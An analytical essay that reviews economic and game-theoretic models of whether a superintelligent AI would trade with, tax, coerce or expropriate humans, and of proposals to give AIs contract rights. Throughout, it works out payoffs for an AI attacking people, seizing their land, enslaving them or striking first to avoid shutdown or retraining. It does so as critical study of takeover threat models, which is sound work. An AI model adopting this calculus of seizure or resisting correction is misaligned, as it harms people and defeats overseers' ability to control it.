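Thompson's paper (revised June 2026) applies Olson's reasoning to an ASI that people can neither punish nor escape. Other parts cover sanctions and competing ASIs. The ASI wants zinc, and each year it can buy the zinc, steal all of it, or tax people by taking some and giving nothing in return.

Let *S* be the haul in the year the ASI first steals everything, *s* the smaller amount it can take in each later year, because people then produce less, and *T* the yearly tax. The discount factor *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff one year later counts today. An income of *T* every year is then worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and stealing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

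*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20. If the ASI steals instead of taxing, it gains 40 in the first year and loses 40 in every later year. The gain and the total loss are equal when *δ* is 0.5, because all the later years together then count as much as the first. An ASI more patient than this will tax.

Thompson expects an ASI to be patient, because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan. But Olson's rulers also had reason to be impatient because they could lose power long before they died, and an AI that expected a newer system to replace it would be in a similar position. Some researchers have proposed designing AIs to care only about the near future, to make them less likely to seek power. Thompson warns against this because, in his model, such an AI would be more likely to steal everything.

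The ASI never trades, however patient it is, because Thompson assumes that it gets less from buying zinc than from any alternative. People survive and keep working, but live on whatever the ASI decides to leave them. In this model, the stronger party therefore has a reason to show restraint but no reason to trade.

An ASI could demand a fixed quantity of output and let people keep everything beyond it. That would elicit much of the extra effort that might otherwise make it worthwhile to pay people for their output. Thompson suggests that an ASI might commit to a fixed tax schedule or a limit on its share, so that people would produce more. It would first have to solve Olson's problem of credibility, since nobody could stop it from changing the terms later.

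### When the land is worth more than the tax

In Thompson's model, the ASI can get zinc only from people who mine it. To test how much this matters, suppose the ASI could instead clear the people away and use their land itself, earning 80 a year after subtracting what the machines and computing power required could have earned elsewhere. The table shows the total value of each policy, with later years discounted by the factor on the left.

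| Discount factor | Tax people every year | Steal everything people make | Clear people away and use the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 120 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 280 | 800 |
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 2,080 | 8,000 |

Seizing is better for the ASI than taxing at every discount factor, because using the land yields 80 a year and taxing yields 60. A very impatient ASI would rather steal what people had made, but it could also do both, taking 100 in the first year and earning 80 from the land in each later year.

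Patience can even make an ASI more likely to clear people away. Doing so would probably require a large effort at the start, in return for an extra 20 a year. Those gains are worth 40 in total to an ASI with a discount factor of 0.5, but 2,000 to one with a discount factor of 0.99. The patient ASI would therefore accept a much larger effort, while a short-sighted one might not think it worthwhile. Thompson's warning against short-sighted AIs holds only if the ASI would do worse without people than by taxing them.

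Olson's warlord had no such option, because he could not farm a province without farmers. Robbing them reduced the next harvest but not the number of acres. Olson compares the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk. A rancher looks after cattle only while they are the best use of the pasture, and sells them if wheat becomes more profitable.

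Thompson argues in his footnote on comparative advantage that an ASI might leave the mining to people because its processing power could be worth more elsewhere. He writes that this creates the "tax base" that the ASI has an interest in preserving.

The footnote accounts for the ASI's computing power but not for the land and energy that people use, and the comparison has to include both. If the ASI could produce 150 a year on the land, but only by using computing power that could earn 100 elsewhere, it would gain just 50 by removing people. A tax of 60 would then be better, and Thompson's result would hold. If the computing power could earn only 70 elsewhere, the ASI would gain 80 by taking the land, and the result would fail. Comparative advantage doesn't ensure that a tax on people's output is worth more to the ASI than the land they use.

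### Payment in advance

Thompson's other model does end in trade. It comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of banditry in west central Africa that draws on the reports of about twenty European travellers. In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans of middlemen went inland from the Angolan coast to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people and was often stronger than the villages it visited, because middlemen controlled the supply of guns to the interior. It could also be far away before anyone organised a pursuit.

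A village that collected ivory and rubber in advance would have tempted a caravan to rob it. If it produced only enough to live on, robbing it would not have been worth the journey, but there would have been nothing to trade either. Leeson argues that villagers solved this problem with credit. They kept few goods in stock, and hunted elephants or gathered rubber only after the middlemen had paid. Much of the payment was in alcohol, tobacco and cloth, which the villagers soon used, so a caravan could not easily take it back. The middlemen sometimes waited years for delivery. A trader who was owed rubber also had a reason to keep the villagers alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them.

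In Thompson's version, an ASI gets only one chance to take from people, who first decide whether to produce a large amount of zinc or only what they need for themselves. Suppose the ASI would gain 100 by stealing the large amount, 50 by buying zinc, 40 by ignoring people and spending its time on something else, and 10 by stealing the little they keep for themselves. If people produce a lot, it steals. If they produce little, stealing is worse than ignoring them, but the ASI can also pay now for zinc that people will mine later. The gain of 50 from buying is then worth 50*β* to it today, where *β* is its discount factor for the delay, so it pays in advance if *β* is at least 40/50, or 0.8, and otherwise ignores them.

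The ASI trades even though it is selfish, far stronger than the people it deals with, and unlikely to meet them again, and even though no court enforces the contract. People are safe because what the ASI wants does not exist until after it has fulfilled its side of the contract.

The model explains less about why people would deliver. Leeson and Thompson both assume that producers gain the same amount whether or not they deliver, except that the creditor takes what little they have if they default. This leaves out the work of producing what they owe. If that work were more of a burden than losing a small stock of food, producers would keep the payment without delivering, and an ASI that foresaw this would not pay them. In Africa a creditor could threaten to take more than food. When a chief failed to repay a trader called Hassani, Hassani seized ten men and ten goats.

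The evidence that credit prevented robbery is mostly about timing. Travellers rarely mention these arrangements until the second half of the century, after Portugal had banned the slave trade in Angola in 1836 and slavery itself in 1858. Leeson infers that credit protected villages from caravans that wanted ivory or rubber but did little against those that wanted slaves, because a village could leave ivory and rubber uncollected until someone paid, while its people were already there to be seized. That may be right, but an elephant hunt takes months, so hunters might have asked even an honest buyer for an advance.

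The terms also depended on how many buyers there were. Leeson notes that a caravan with no competitors could have offered villagers barely more than they would have had without trade. Where several caravans came, some villagers did well, and one traveller complained that people with plenty of cloth asked more than he could afford. Thompson suggests his model could describe many ASIs with insecure claims on the same people. Those ASIs might compete as the caravans did, while a single ASI could pay much less.

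### Taking the deposit as well as the ore

Zinc in the ground, like rubber in the forest, is safe from theft only if the ASI cannot collect it. The middlemen were constantly travelling to trade, so they left the gathering to villagers. An ASI with mining machines could take the whole deposit, and humans who refused to dig would deprive it only of their labour.

Leeson's article describes a similar case, in which some villages held much of their wealth in livestock and slaves, which they could not hide or leave unharvested. The value of what a caravan could steal then replaces the value of staying home in the condition for trade. In the zinc example, suppose the ASI could gain 45 by seizing the deposit and mining it. It would pay in advance only if its discount factor were at least 45/50, or 0.9. If it could gain 70 by seizing the deposit, it would not pay in advance however patient it was,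 because it could gain at most 50 by buying.

Villages with livestock demanded tribute from caravans that came to trade. Leeson interprets the tribute as insurance, because peaceful middlemen paid it for permission to trade and it compensated villagers for their losses to violent ones. The arrangement worked because some caravans already preferred trade to robbery. It would not help people facing a single ASI that would rather take the mine than trade.

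### Making people work

Even if an ASI needed human labour, it might force people to dig. Thompson's credit model leaves this out, because his ASI can only trade, steal or ignore people. Forced labour in the same part of Africa shows why the omission matters. In the 1890s the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium controlled personally, also wanted wild rubber. Its agents and the companies it licensed set quotas for villages and held women hostage until the men brought enough. These threats got them rubber that nobody had yet collected.

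*The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (Domar, 1970) offers a hypothesis about when this kind of coercion is profitable. Russian peasants were free in 1550, and most were serfs a century later. The Russian state was fighting long wars and gave its soldiers land instead of wages, expecting them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But land was plentiful, especially after Russia conquered the Volga region, and a peasant who didn't like the terms could leave. A landowner had to offer him about as much as he could earn on his own farm, which left the landowner almost nothing. So the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

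Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, although any two of them can. He adds that plentiful land does not lead to serfdom unless a government cooperates. The northern United States had plenty of land but became a region of family farms. England is another awkward case for him, because the Black Death made labour scarce there but serfdom did not return.

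If Domar is right, the value of people's labour does not necessarily protect their freedom. An employer who cannot easily replace workers has good reason to keep them alive, but also to stop them from leaving. Domar also argues that slavery ends when workers become so numerous that wages fall to subsistence. A hired man then costs little more than a slave, so there is no point in owning people, and the valuable thing to own is land.

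Domar's landowners still needed someone to farm their land. In sixteenth-century England, however, many landowners replaced crops with sheep, which needed fewer workers, and Thomas More wrote of sheep devouring men. An ASI with cheap machine labour would be more like these English landowners than Domar's. It would gain little from owning or hiring people, but it could still want their land.

Domar also explains why an employer might keep using force when free people would produce more. If a free worker produces 50 and is paid 30, while a forced worker produces 35 and costs 10 to feed and guard, the employer makes 20 from the free worker and 25 from the forced one. Hiring the free worker is more profitable only if that worker produces more than 55. Murphy can therefore be right that slavery makes almost everyone poorer, even if the slaveholder has no reason to stop.

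Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. An employer offers a worker a contract with a wage for success and a punishment for failure. The employer can also invest in "guns", which include guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly courts as well as actual weapons. These make refusing the contract worse for the worker, so the employer can offer a lower wage. The employer pays the wage only when the worker succeeds, so lowering it saves more when the worker succeeds more often. Employers who want more effort therefore use more coercion.

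In the model, coercion increases with the worker's productivity and the price of what they make. It decreases when force takes more resources or workers have better alternatives. Coercion increases effort but reduces the total welfare of workers and employers, because employers spend resources on taking income from workers. An ASI would be in the position where the model predicts the most coercion if it needed human labour, could use force with few resources and faced people who had no good alternatives.

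In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, scarce labour raises the price of what workers produce, which encourages coercion, but it can also give workers better alternatives, such as jobs in a nearby town, which discourages it. They suggest that this could explain why serfdom declined in western Europe as the population fell but became more common in the east. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* tested the overall effect using data from 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. Landlords used more coercion where there was more land per worker, as Domar expected, although the effect weakened as the amount of land increased. All the villages were in a society that already had serfdom, so the data don't show why it began.

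Work that requires care or specialised skill may be an exception. In an extension of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, workers avoid learning skills that are useful only to their current employer, because the employer would coerce them more if they became more productive. An ASI that wanted such work might therefore do better to pay for it. This seems the most promising way for people to earn wages by threatening to withhold effort, but it isn't secure. Domar notes that many slaves in the American South were skilled craftsmen, and an ASI that could watch people closely would depend less on their goodwill.

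Forced labour still exists. *Contagious Coercion* (Raster, 2023) cites an International Labour Organization estimate that at least 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

Thompson accepts that his ASI might enslave people, but argues that it would then be a rational slave owner, providing food, healthcare and even education if these increased what people produced over time. This would give the ASI a reason to avoid pointless cruelty, but no reason to look after people too old or ill to work, or to keep slaves who produce less than their upkeep. Olson makes the same point about hunter-gatherers, who rarely kept captives because captives could not find enough surplus food to justify the effort of guarding them.

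### An ASI that needs nothing people make

Thompson mainly argues that great strength and bad goals are not enough to make an ASI take everything. He is right, and many accounts of AI catastrophe skip this step. Even a completely selfish ASI would have a reason to keep people alive and productive if it depended on human output that it could not replace. Thompson does not promise peaceful trade, and he acknowledges that people would be worse off at each stage as their position weakened.

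Thompson's list of conditions for total confiscation (no punishment, no escape and an impatient ASI) is incomplete, however. A patient ASI can still take everything if it would earn more from people's land and energy than from what people produce with them. Thompson comes close to this case at the end of his paper, where he considers a self-sufficient ASI. He writes that it would have little reason to steal but might do great damage as a side effect, such as through pollution, and that people might be able to bribe it to do less.

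But an ASI that needed no human labour could still need land for solar panels. To bribe it not to use that land, people would have to offer something worth more to it than the land. Since it wouldn't need their work, they could offer only things they owned, which it might be able to take.

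## Whether repeated trade outweighs one seizure

An ASI that could take people's land might still leave it to them if it expected to gain more from many years of trade. A seizure happens only once, and it ends trade that could have continued. Salib and Goldstein base their case for AI rights on this comparison and assign numbers to it.

### The game behind the proposal

Salib and Goldstein start from present law, which gives AIs no rights or duties. People and a misaligned AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack by people includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by the AI is anything that would permanently stop people from pursuing their own goals. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

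| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Fighting wastes resources, so the two sides have 6,000 between them if neither attacks, 5,000 if one does and 2,000 if both do. But each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would prefer mutual peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, an outcome where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

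Several simple remedies fail. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court could enforce it after a successful attack. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little when it already expects people to shut it down. People could also promise not to delete the AI while still making it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this leaves the AI with 1,500 and people with 3,500, and neither side wants to change course. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such promise would work. The AI would need at least 1,000 to obey, and people would need at least 3,000 to prefer this to leaving the AI alone, for a total of at least 4,000.

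Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs trade under the same private law as corporations. An AI would need property rights, because otherwise someone could take whatever it earned. It would also need the right to sue for harm, because if people could harm it for refusing an offer, the offer would be closer to a threat. With these rights, AIs and people could make ordinary bargains, such as exchanging computing power for a new vaccine. If nobody enforces a bargain, each side gains by taking what the other provides and giving nothing back, so they don't trade, and each gets a payoff of 1 from what it already has. If courts enforce the bargain, they trade and each gets 3.

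One trade gives each side a payoff of 3, far less than the 5,000 from an attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would then do better to keep trading than to attack.

### Patience and the return on what is taken

This total counts the last exchange as much as the first. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that they ignore discounting, and that including it would generally just mean more rounds before trade was better. That is true only if the AI is very patient. With a discount factor *δ* for each round, an endless series of payoffs of 3, starting now, is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) today, which reaches 5,000 only if *δ* is at least 0.9994.

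| Discount factor per round | Value today of 3 a round for ever | Rounds needed to exceed 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 1,667 |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 1,824 |
| 0.9995 | 6,000 | 3,583 |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | Never enough |
| 0.99 | 300 | Never enough |

How patient an AI would have to be depends on how long a round lasts. If a round lasts a day, a factor of 0.9994 means valuing a payoff a year from now at about 80 per cent of the same payoff today, which does not require unusual patience. If a round lasts a year, the AI has to value next year's payoff at 99.94 per cent of this year's. A risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance each round of finding a better supplier, it can expect only 3,000 from trade even if it doesn't discount the future.

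Salib and Goldstein write that only the order of the payoffs matters in their first game, not their exact sizes. The sizes do matter when they compare repeated trade with one attack, and they give no evidence that an exchange would be worth 3 when a seizure was worth 5,000.

Patience does not make trade the better choice if the attacker can use what it has taken. In the game, the 5,000 earns nothing after it is seized, but land, power stations and computers would keep producing. With a return of 0.1 per cent, 5,000 yields 5 a round, while trade yields 3. A more patient AI would value both streams more highly, but the stream from seizure would always be larger. Saving the proceeds of trade and investing them at the same rate would not make up the difference, because an endless series of payoffs of 3 is worth only 3,000 at that rate.

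A fairer comparison is somewhat better for trade, because an AI that trades also keeps its own resources. In the first game, peace without trade is worth 3,000 to each side. Each exchange then adds 2, since an AI would get 1 without it. Seizure is ahead by only 2,000, which trade can make up in 1,000 rounds without discounting, or eventually if *δ* is above 0.999. If resources return 0.1 per cent a round, the trading AI gets 3 a round from its own resources and 2 from trade, which equals the attacker's 5. At any higher return, seizure is better.

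Salib and Goldstein could reply that the 5,000 already includes everything the attacker would ever produce with the resources. That would answer the objection about returns, but the need for patience would remain. A fixed figure of 5,000 would also be harder to justify for an AI that could use the resources far better than people do. Whether repeated trade outweighs one seizure depends on how the gain from trade in each period compares with what people's resources would produce for the AI in the same period. In the energy example, the gain from trade was a third of a unit a year, compared with the 10 units a year that the AI would get from people's resources.

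### Whether capable AIs would keep trading

Salib and Goldstein think rights would matter only for moderately powerful AIs, meaning those that people can't reliably control but that couldn't reliably overpower humanity. They expect few AIs to be powerful enough to ignore both the risks of attacking and the gains from trade. They also argue that trade generally becomes more valuable to an AI as it improves, because the AI gives up more valuable work whenever it does a task that people could do instead.

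Improvement in an AI's abilities can raise the value of seizure as well as the value of trade. Suppose an AI searches for primes, and a person's repairs save it one hour of chip time a day, while seizing people's chips would give it ten hours a day. If it finds 1,000 primes an hour, the repairs are worth up to 1,000 primes a day and the seizure is worth 10,000. If it becomes ten times better at finding primes, those values rise to 10,000 and 100,000. Greater ability favours trade only if it makes people's work more valuable relative to their resources.

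Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might build working fusion reactors and would then be short of chips rather than the energy people need to live. They also expect people to learn new kinds of work that complement what AIs do. AIs would have reason to help, by telling people what work they would pay for and perhaps by developing brain implants that made people more capable. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI progress could make human skills obsolete within years instead of decades, and many people could not retrain that fast.

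They add that work requiring humans could take up a larger share of the economy as AIs made other things cheaper, an effect called Baumol's cost disease. In the twentieth century, farming and manufacturing became more productive and shrank as a share of the economy. But human work's share could grow because people were buying more from each other, which would not give an AI a reason for peace unless the AI wanted the work itself.

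Evidence from human societies gives some support to the idea that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. Such correlations are hard to interpret, because people also trade more with those they don't expect to fight. An experiment that avoids this problem found that Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But it measured votes, and the investors were not choosing between trading with Palestinian companies and seizing them.

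### Peace that depends on trust

Even if the future gains from trade are worth more than 5,000 to each side, say 10,000, mutual attack is still an equilibrium.

| One side's choice | Its payoff if the other attacks | Its payoff if the other trades |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Trade | 0 | 10,000 |

Each side does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, and to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein call this a stag hunt or assurance game. Contract rights make peace possible in their model, but each side still has to trust the other enough to choose it.

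The more trade is worth, the less trust they need. If trade will be worth 10,000, an AI should trade as long as it thinks there is at least a one in six chance that people will too. At 6,000, it needs an even chance. Peace becomes an equilibrium once trade is worth more than 5,000, but just above that point it is very fragile. After 1,667 rounds, trade is worth 5,001, and the AI would have to be 99.9 per cent sure that people would not attack.

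Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation is rational partly because it is risk-dominant. In a symmetrical game like this one, that means it is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or attack. They give an example in an appendix, with smaller numbers and three rounds. A one-sided attack is worth 10 to the attacker, a mutual attack is worth 2 to each side, and each round of trade is worth 4 to each side, for a total of 12. They call cooperation the only risk-dominant equilibrium, but the two choices tie with these numbers. At even odds, trading is worth 6 on average (12 if the other side trades, 0 if it attacks), and so is attacking (10 if the other side trades, 2 if it attacks).

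They think people could build trust by granting AIs rights early, before AIs are able to attack. This would be more convincing than a promise because owners would give up some of what they could otherwise take from AIs. Many small contracts could then build a record of good conduct on both sides.

Mutual dependence can also change the payoffs, though a moderate amount may not be enough to prevent conflict. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reworks the first game for an AI that already runs supply chains and helps to manage power grids. Peace is worth 3,500 to each side, a one-sided attack is worth 3,000 to people or 4,000 to the AI, and mutual attack is worth 500 to each. People no longer gain by attacking a peaceful AI, but the AI still gains by attacking peaceful people. People therefore expect an attack and attack too, so mutual attack remains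 the only equilibrium.

In another version, the AI also depends on people to maintain and expand its data centres. Peace is worth 4,000 to each side, and a one-sided attack is worth only 3,000 to the AI. Peace then becomes an equilibrium, though mutual attack remains one. These payoffs are invented too, but they illustrate that peace is an equilibrium only if each side would lose at least as much as it gained by attacking.

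### A partner that will be stronger later

The three-round example also depends on how Salib and Goldstein count an attacker's winnings. After two rounds of trade, each side has 8. A third round of trade would raise that to 12, while an attack would raise it only to 10, because Salib and Goldstein treat 10 as the attacker's total for the whole game. It seems more natural to let the attacker keep its 8 and add 10. Both sides would then attack in the third round. Since each side could foresee this, each would do better to attack in the second round, and by the same reasoning in the first.

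Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote that lasting cooperation requires a game with no fixed number of rounds. Trade between people and AIs would have no official last round, but a foreseeable change in power could have an effect similar to one. If people expect an AI to become strong enough to do without them, they have reason to act against it before that happens.

Because of Fearon's commitment problem, a better offer may not prevent a war. Suppose people would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war this year, the AI would have the same chance next year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of all resources. People would expect 72 per cent of the original resources from fighting now. The AI could promise to leave them 75 per cent for ever, which both sides would prefer to a war this year. But next year the AI would expect 72 per cent from fighting, so it would no longer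 be willing to leave people more than 28 per cent.

The AI could offer to let people have everything this year, but if their discount factor for a year is above about 0.39, they care enough about the future that they would still do better to attack now. The war would destroy a fifth of everything, and both sides could have avoided it if the AI had been able to make a binding commitment.

If the change were slower, and the AI's chance of winning would rise only from 10 to 20 per cent, the AI could still accept leaving people up to 84 per cent next year, and they would have no need to fight. But a long series of small changes could leave people with very little, even if war was not clearly better for them in any single year.

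Salib and Goldstein call this danger the Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* also lists shifts in power among the likely causes of conflict. *Freeing Thucydides* gives disarmament as another example. A country's neighbours can promise not to take advantage if it disarms, but they can break the promise once it has.

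The same reasoning applies to governments that fear a rival's AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops ASI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that other countries might take extreme preventive action if they believed powerful AI would let the United States shift the balance of power dramatically, even though it may never do so. They suggest that the United States could reduce this risk by showing that it would not use AI to threaten other nations' survival. An AI with no intention of attacking would face the same risk of preventive action from humans who feared it.

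Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights avoid the trap because trade makes both sides better off. Trade gives people a reason to wait, but it doesn't bind the AI later. It may also shift power to the AI faster, because the AI can spend its earnings on chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that trades peacefully, becomes much stronger and then attacks when people can no longer win. They reply that an AI of moderate power would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst, rights would only delay a war. This follows from their first game, but the delay could still leave people much worse off if they would have had a good chance of winning the earlier war.

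They propose several ways to slow the change. AIs would not have a general right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. The law could forbid them to acquire weapons or political influence, and require them to tell regulators how they used computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if it had done no harm yet. These rules would address the commitment problem directly, provided that people could still enforce them against an AI growing stronger.

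### People as the stronger party

For now, people are the ones who can take without paying, because the law lets a company own its AI systems and everything they earn, and copy, change or delete them. The forum post *AI welfare vs. AI rights* compares this legal position to slavery. The same test therefore applies to people, who can own an AI instead of paying it.

Suppose an AI produces 100 a round, after running costs, and its owner keeps all of it. If the AI could make contracts and demanded a fifth of its output for its own goals, the owner would get 80. The owner would earn more this way only if the AI produced more than 125 when it worked for itself. Domar's slaveholders faced the same calculation.

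In Salib and Goldstein's game, people who attack an AI get 5,000 and the game ends. But the game counts retraining and total control as attacks, and a successfully retrained AI keeps working. Even if the owner deletes it, a replacement can take over. Salib and Goldstein note that a company would much prefer an AI whose goals overlap 80 per cent with its own to one with a 40 per cent overlap. Ownership brings in income every round, just as trade does, so repeating the game gives an owner no reason to start paying the AI.

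The risk that control will fail might also deter an owner from expropriating an AI, because a capable AI could resist or escape. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a company that shuts down a misaligned AI gets the benefit, while most of the people the AI might harm in response have no stake in the company. An owner's decision could therefore be profitable for the company but much too dangerous for everyone else. For this reason they want the law to change, since they don't expect companies to give obsolete systems their own bank accounts voluntarily.

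AIs might also work better if they were free. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that unfree labour is much worse for growth and technological progress than free labour. It cites work by the economists Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who found that farm productivity in Russia rose substantially after the abolition of serfdom. That is good evidence about people, but serfs had their own reasons to hold back effort, which their owners could not change, whereas a company can train an AI to work hard without paying it.

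Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights early would be a convincing signal because people would be giving up the chance to dominate weak AIs and keep everything they produced. But in a footnote they add that bargaining might be worth more to people than domination, even with weak AIs. If it is, owners would already have a reason to pay AIs, and granting rights would show what was in the owners' interest without requiring a sacrifice. If it isn't, owners would have a continuing reason to take the rights back. Salib and Goldstein raise the same objection to a promise not to delete AIs. They think an AI would not believe it because keeping the promise would make people worse off.

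They also expect people to override AI rights after a frightening incident, such as a failed takeover, and present this as a reason not to worry about granting rights too early. But an AI could expect the same, and it might not trust people to distinguish the AI that had attacked from one that had kept every contract.

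## Courts, rivals and reputation

A supermarket chain could take a small dairy's milk by force, but it pays, partly because the police would arrest the thieves and partly because other farmers might stop supplying the chain. Anyone who expects an ASI to buy from people for the same reasons has to explain who would punish it for stealing and why they would do so.

### Taking when nobody punishes

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy with no punishment. The stock of goods is fixed, and everyone knows who is stronger than whom. A stronger agent can take whatever a weaker one has, and taking it uses up no resources. The economy is in equilibrium when no agent could do better by taking from someone weaker or picking up goods that nobody holds.

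In this equilibrium, the strongest agent has its favourite bundle of goods, the second strongest has the best of what is left, and so on. Suppose there are 110 units of energy and three agents who, from strongest to weakest, can use at most 60, 40 and 40 units. The strongest ends up with 60, the second with 40 and the weakest with the remaining 10, regardless of who held the energy at the start. If the strongest could always use more, it would take all 110 units. Piccione and Rubinstein defend their limit on consumption on the grounds that people can physically consume only so much, but this wouldn't restrain an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible.

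Under standard assumptions, the equilibrium is also efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Economists often praise competitive markets for the same property. Rubinstein calls the article a rhetorical exercise meant to expose the message that economics students get from their textbooks. Applied to AI, the efficiency result shows that an ASI could take everything and still leave no possible gains from trade unused.

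The prediction about who gets what depends on the model's exact assumptions about preferences and consumption. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, find that slightly weaker assumptions allow other equilibria, which they attribute to the model having agents take from others one at a time. A more important limitation for arguments about AI is that weak agents in the model cannot join forces against a strong one, as people do when they set up courts and police.

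### Punishing an ASI or moving away

In Thompson's sanctions model, the ASI buys zinc only if people would rather punish a theft than put up with it. Suppose stealing is worth 100 to the ASI if nobody responds, buying is worth 50, and a punished theft leaves it with a loss of 20. People would lose 30 from the theft. If they would lose 10 by recovering the zinc and punishing the ASI, they will do it, so the ASI buys. If they would lose 40, they will put up with the theft, so the ASI steals.

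Thompson observes that people might reasonably tolerate some theft by an ASI, as societies tolerate some crime. But an ASI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time. If people lost 8 from each theft but would lose another 10 by punishing it, they would never respond, however many thefts there were. People could avoid this by punishing small thefts to deter later ones, as shops prosecute shoplifters over goods worth less than the legal fees. Thompson's model includes only one theft, so the people in it have no later thefts to deter.

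The people who punish the ASI in this model are also its victims. A third party would compare what it would lose by punishing with what it lost from the theft, which might be nothing. Other AIs may be the only ones strong enough to punish an ASI, but they would need some reason to care about what it did to humans.

Thompson's second model replaces punishment with rivalry between several equally strong ASIs, each controlling an area. People can move part of their zinc production from one area to another. If the local ASI steals everything, people leave for good. It can prevent this by "skimming", taking little enough that they prefer to stay.

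The ASI skims under the same condition as it taxed people who couldn't leave, except that *T* is now its yearly income from skimming and *s* is what it could still take each year after people had left. The more production people can take with them, the lower *s* is and the less patient the ASI has to be to choose skimming. If *S*, the first year's haul from stealing everything, is again 100 and *T* is 60, the ASI needs a discount factor of at least 0.8 when *s* is 50, but only 0.4 when *s* is 0.

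As in the taxation model, the local ASI never pays for zinc, because Thompson assumes buying is worth less to it than even *s*. Other ASIs also take zinc without paying, so the local ASI only has to treat people slightly better than its rivals do. Thompson suggests a rival might take less because it needs less zinc, is more benevolent, or has a comparative advantage in stealing.

Competition could lead an ASI to pay under different assumptions. Suppose rivals paid for zinc, people would leave any ASI that didn't, and buying was worth 25 a year to the local ASI while *s* was 20. With *S* still at 100, the local ASI would do better to pay than to steal if its discount factor were above about 0.94. This is closer to how employers compete for workers, but it depends on at least one rival offering to pay.

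The threat to leave also works only against an ASI that wants what people produce. People can't take their fields or the sunlight with them, so an ASI that wanted these would be glad if people left. Thompson adds that people may have nowhere to go if the ASIs collude or one becomes much stronger than the rest.

### An AI that cannot control its own enforcer

Gans's *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* adapts the jungle model to argue that an AI might not seize resources even if nobody else could stop it. The paper's paperclip AI starts with no power to take anything. To gain that power, it would have to build a second AI that specialised in accumulating power. The second AI would have a different goal and would soon be the stronger one, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources as well. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the second AI on. It is willing to build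 AIs that research better ways of making paperclips, because they would have no power to take its resources.

People who worry about paperclip AIs think humans can't control a more capable system with different goals. Gans grants this and points out that the paperclip AI would have the same problem with the AI it built. It might try instructing the second AI to seize resources, hand them over and stop. But the second AI could never be certain that it had finished, so it might keep accumulating power in case it needed more.

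The result depends on the assumption that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with their own goals. Gans acknowledges that if a single AI could learn to seize resources while keeping its original goal, the danger would return. The paperclip AI might also build a second AI that shared its goal. Thompson deliberately considers an ASI strong enough to control any AIs that work for it.

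The second AI wouldn't have to be reliable. Suppose the paperclip AI could make 1,000 paperclips by trading peacefully, 100,000 if the second AI obeyed it, and none if the second AI turned on it. If the paperclip AI cared only about the average number of paperclips, it would take the risk whenever the chance of obedience was above 1 per cent, but in Gans's model that chance is zero.

Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would have to get everything through voluntary trade and so couldn't make humans worse off. This conclusion is too strong, because an AI that never stole could still price people out of land and food.

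### A property system that AIs need themselves

If there were many AIs, they might want protection from each other. The economist Robin Hanson has argued for years that people should worry less about whether future AIs share their values than about whether people and AIs live under the same law. *Seek Peace, Not Values* responds to the fear that richer competitors will threaten the survival of one's descendants by arguing that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of those descendants alive.

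Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* develops this argument. Like Salib and Goldstein, Assadi wants AIs to have legal rights, but he doesn't assume that AIs will need human labour. He argues that even if people lived entirely on income from land and shares, AIs would leave their property alone, because taking it would make everyone else's less secure.

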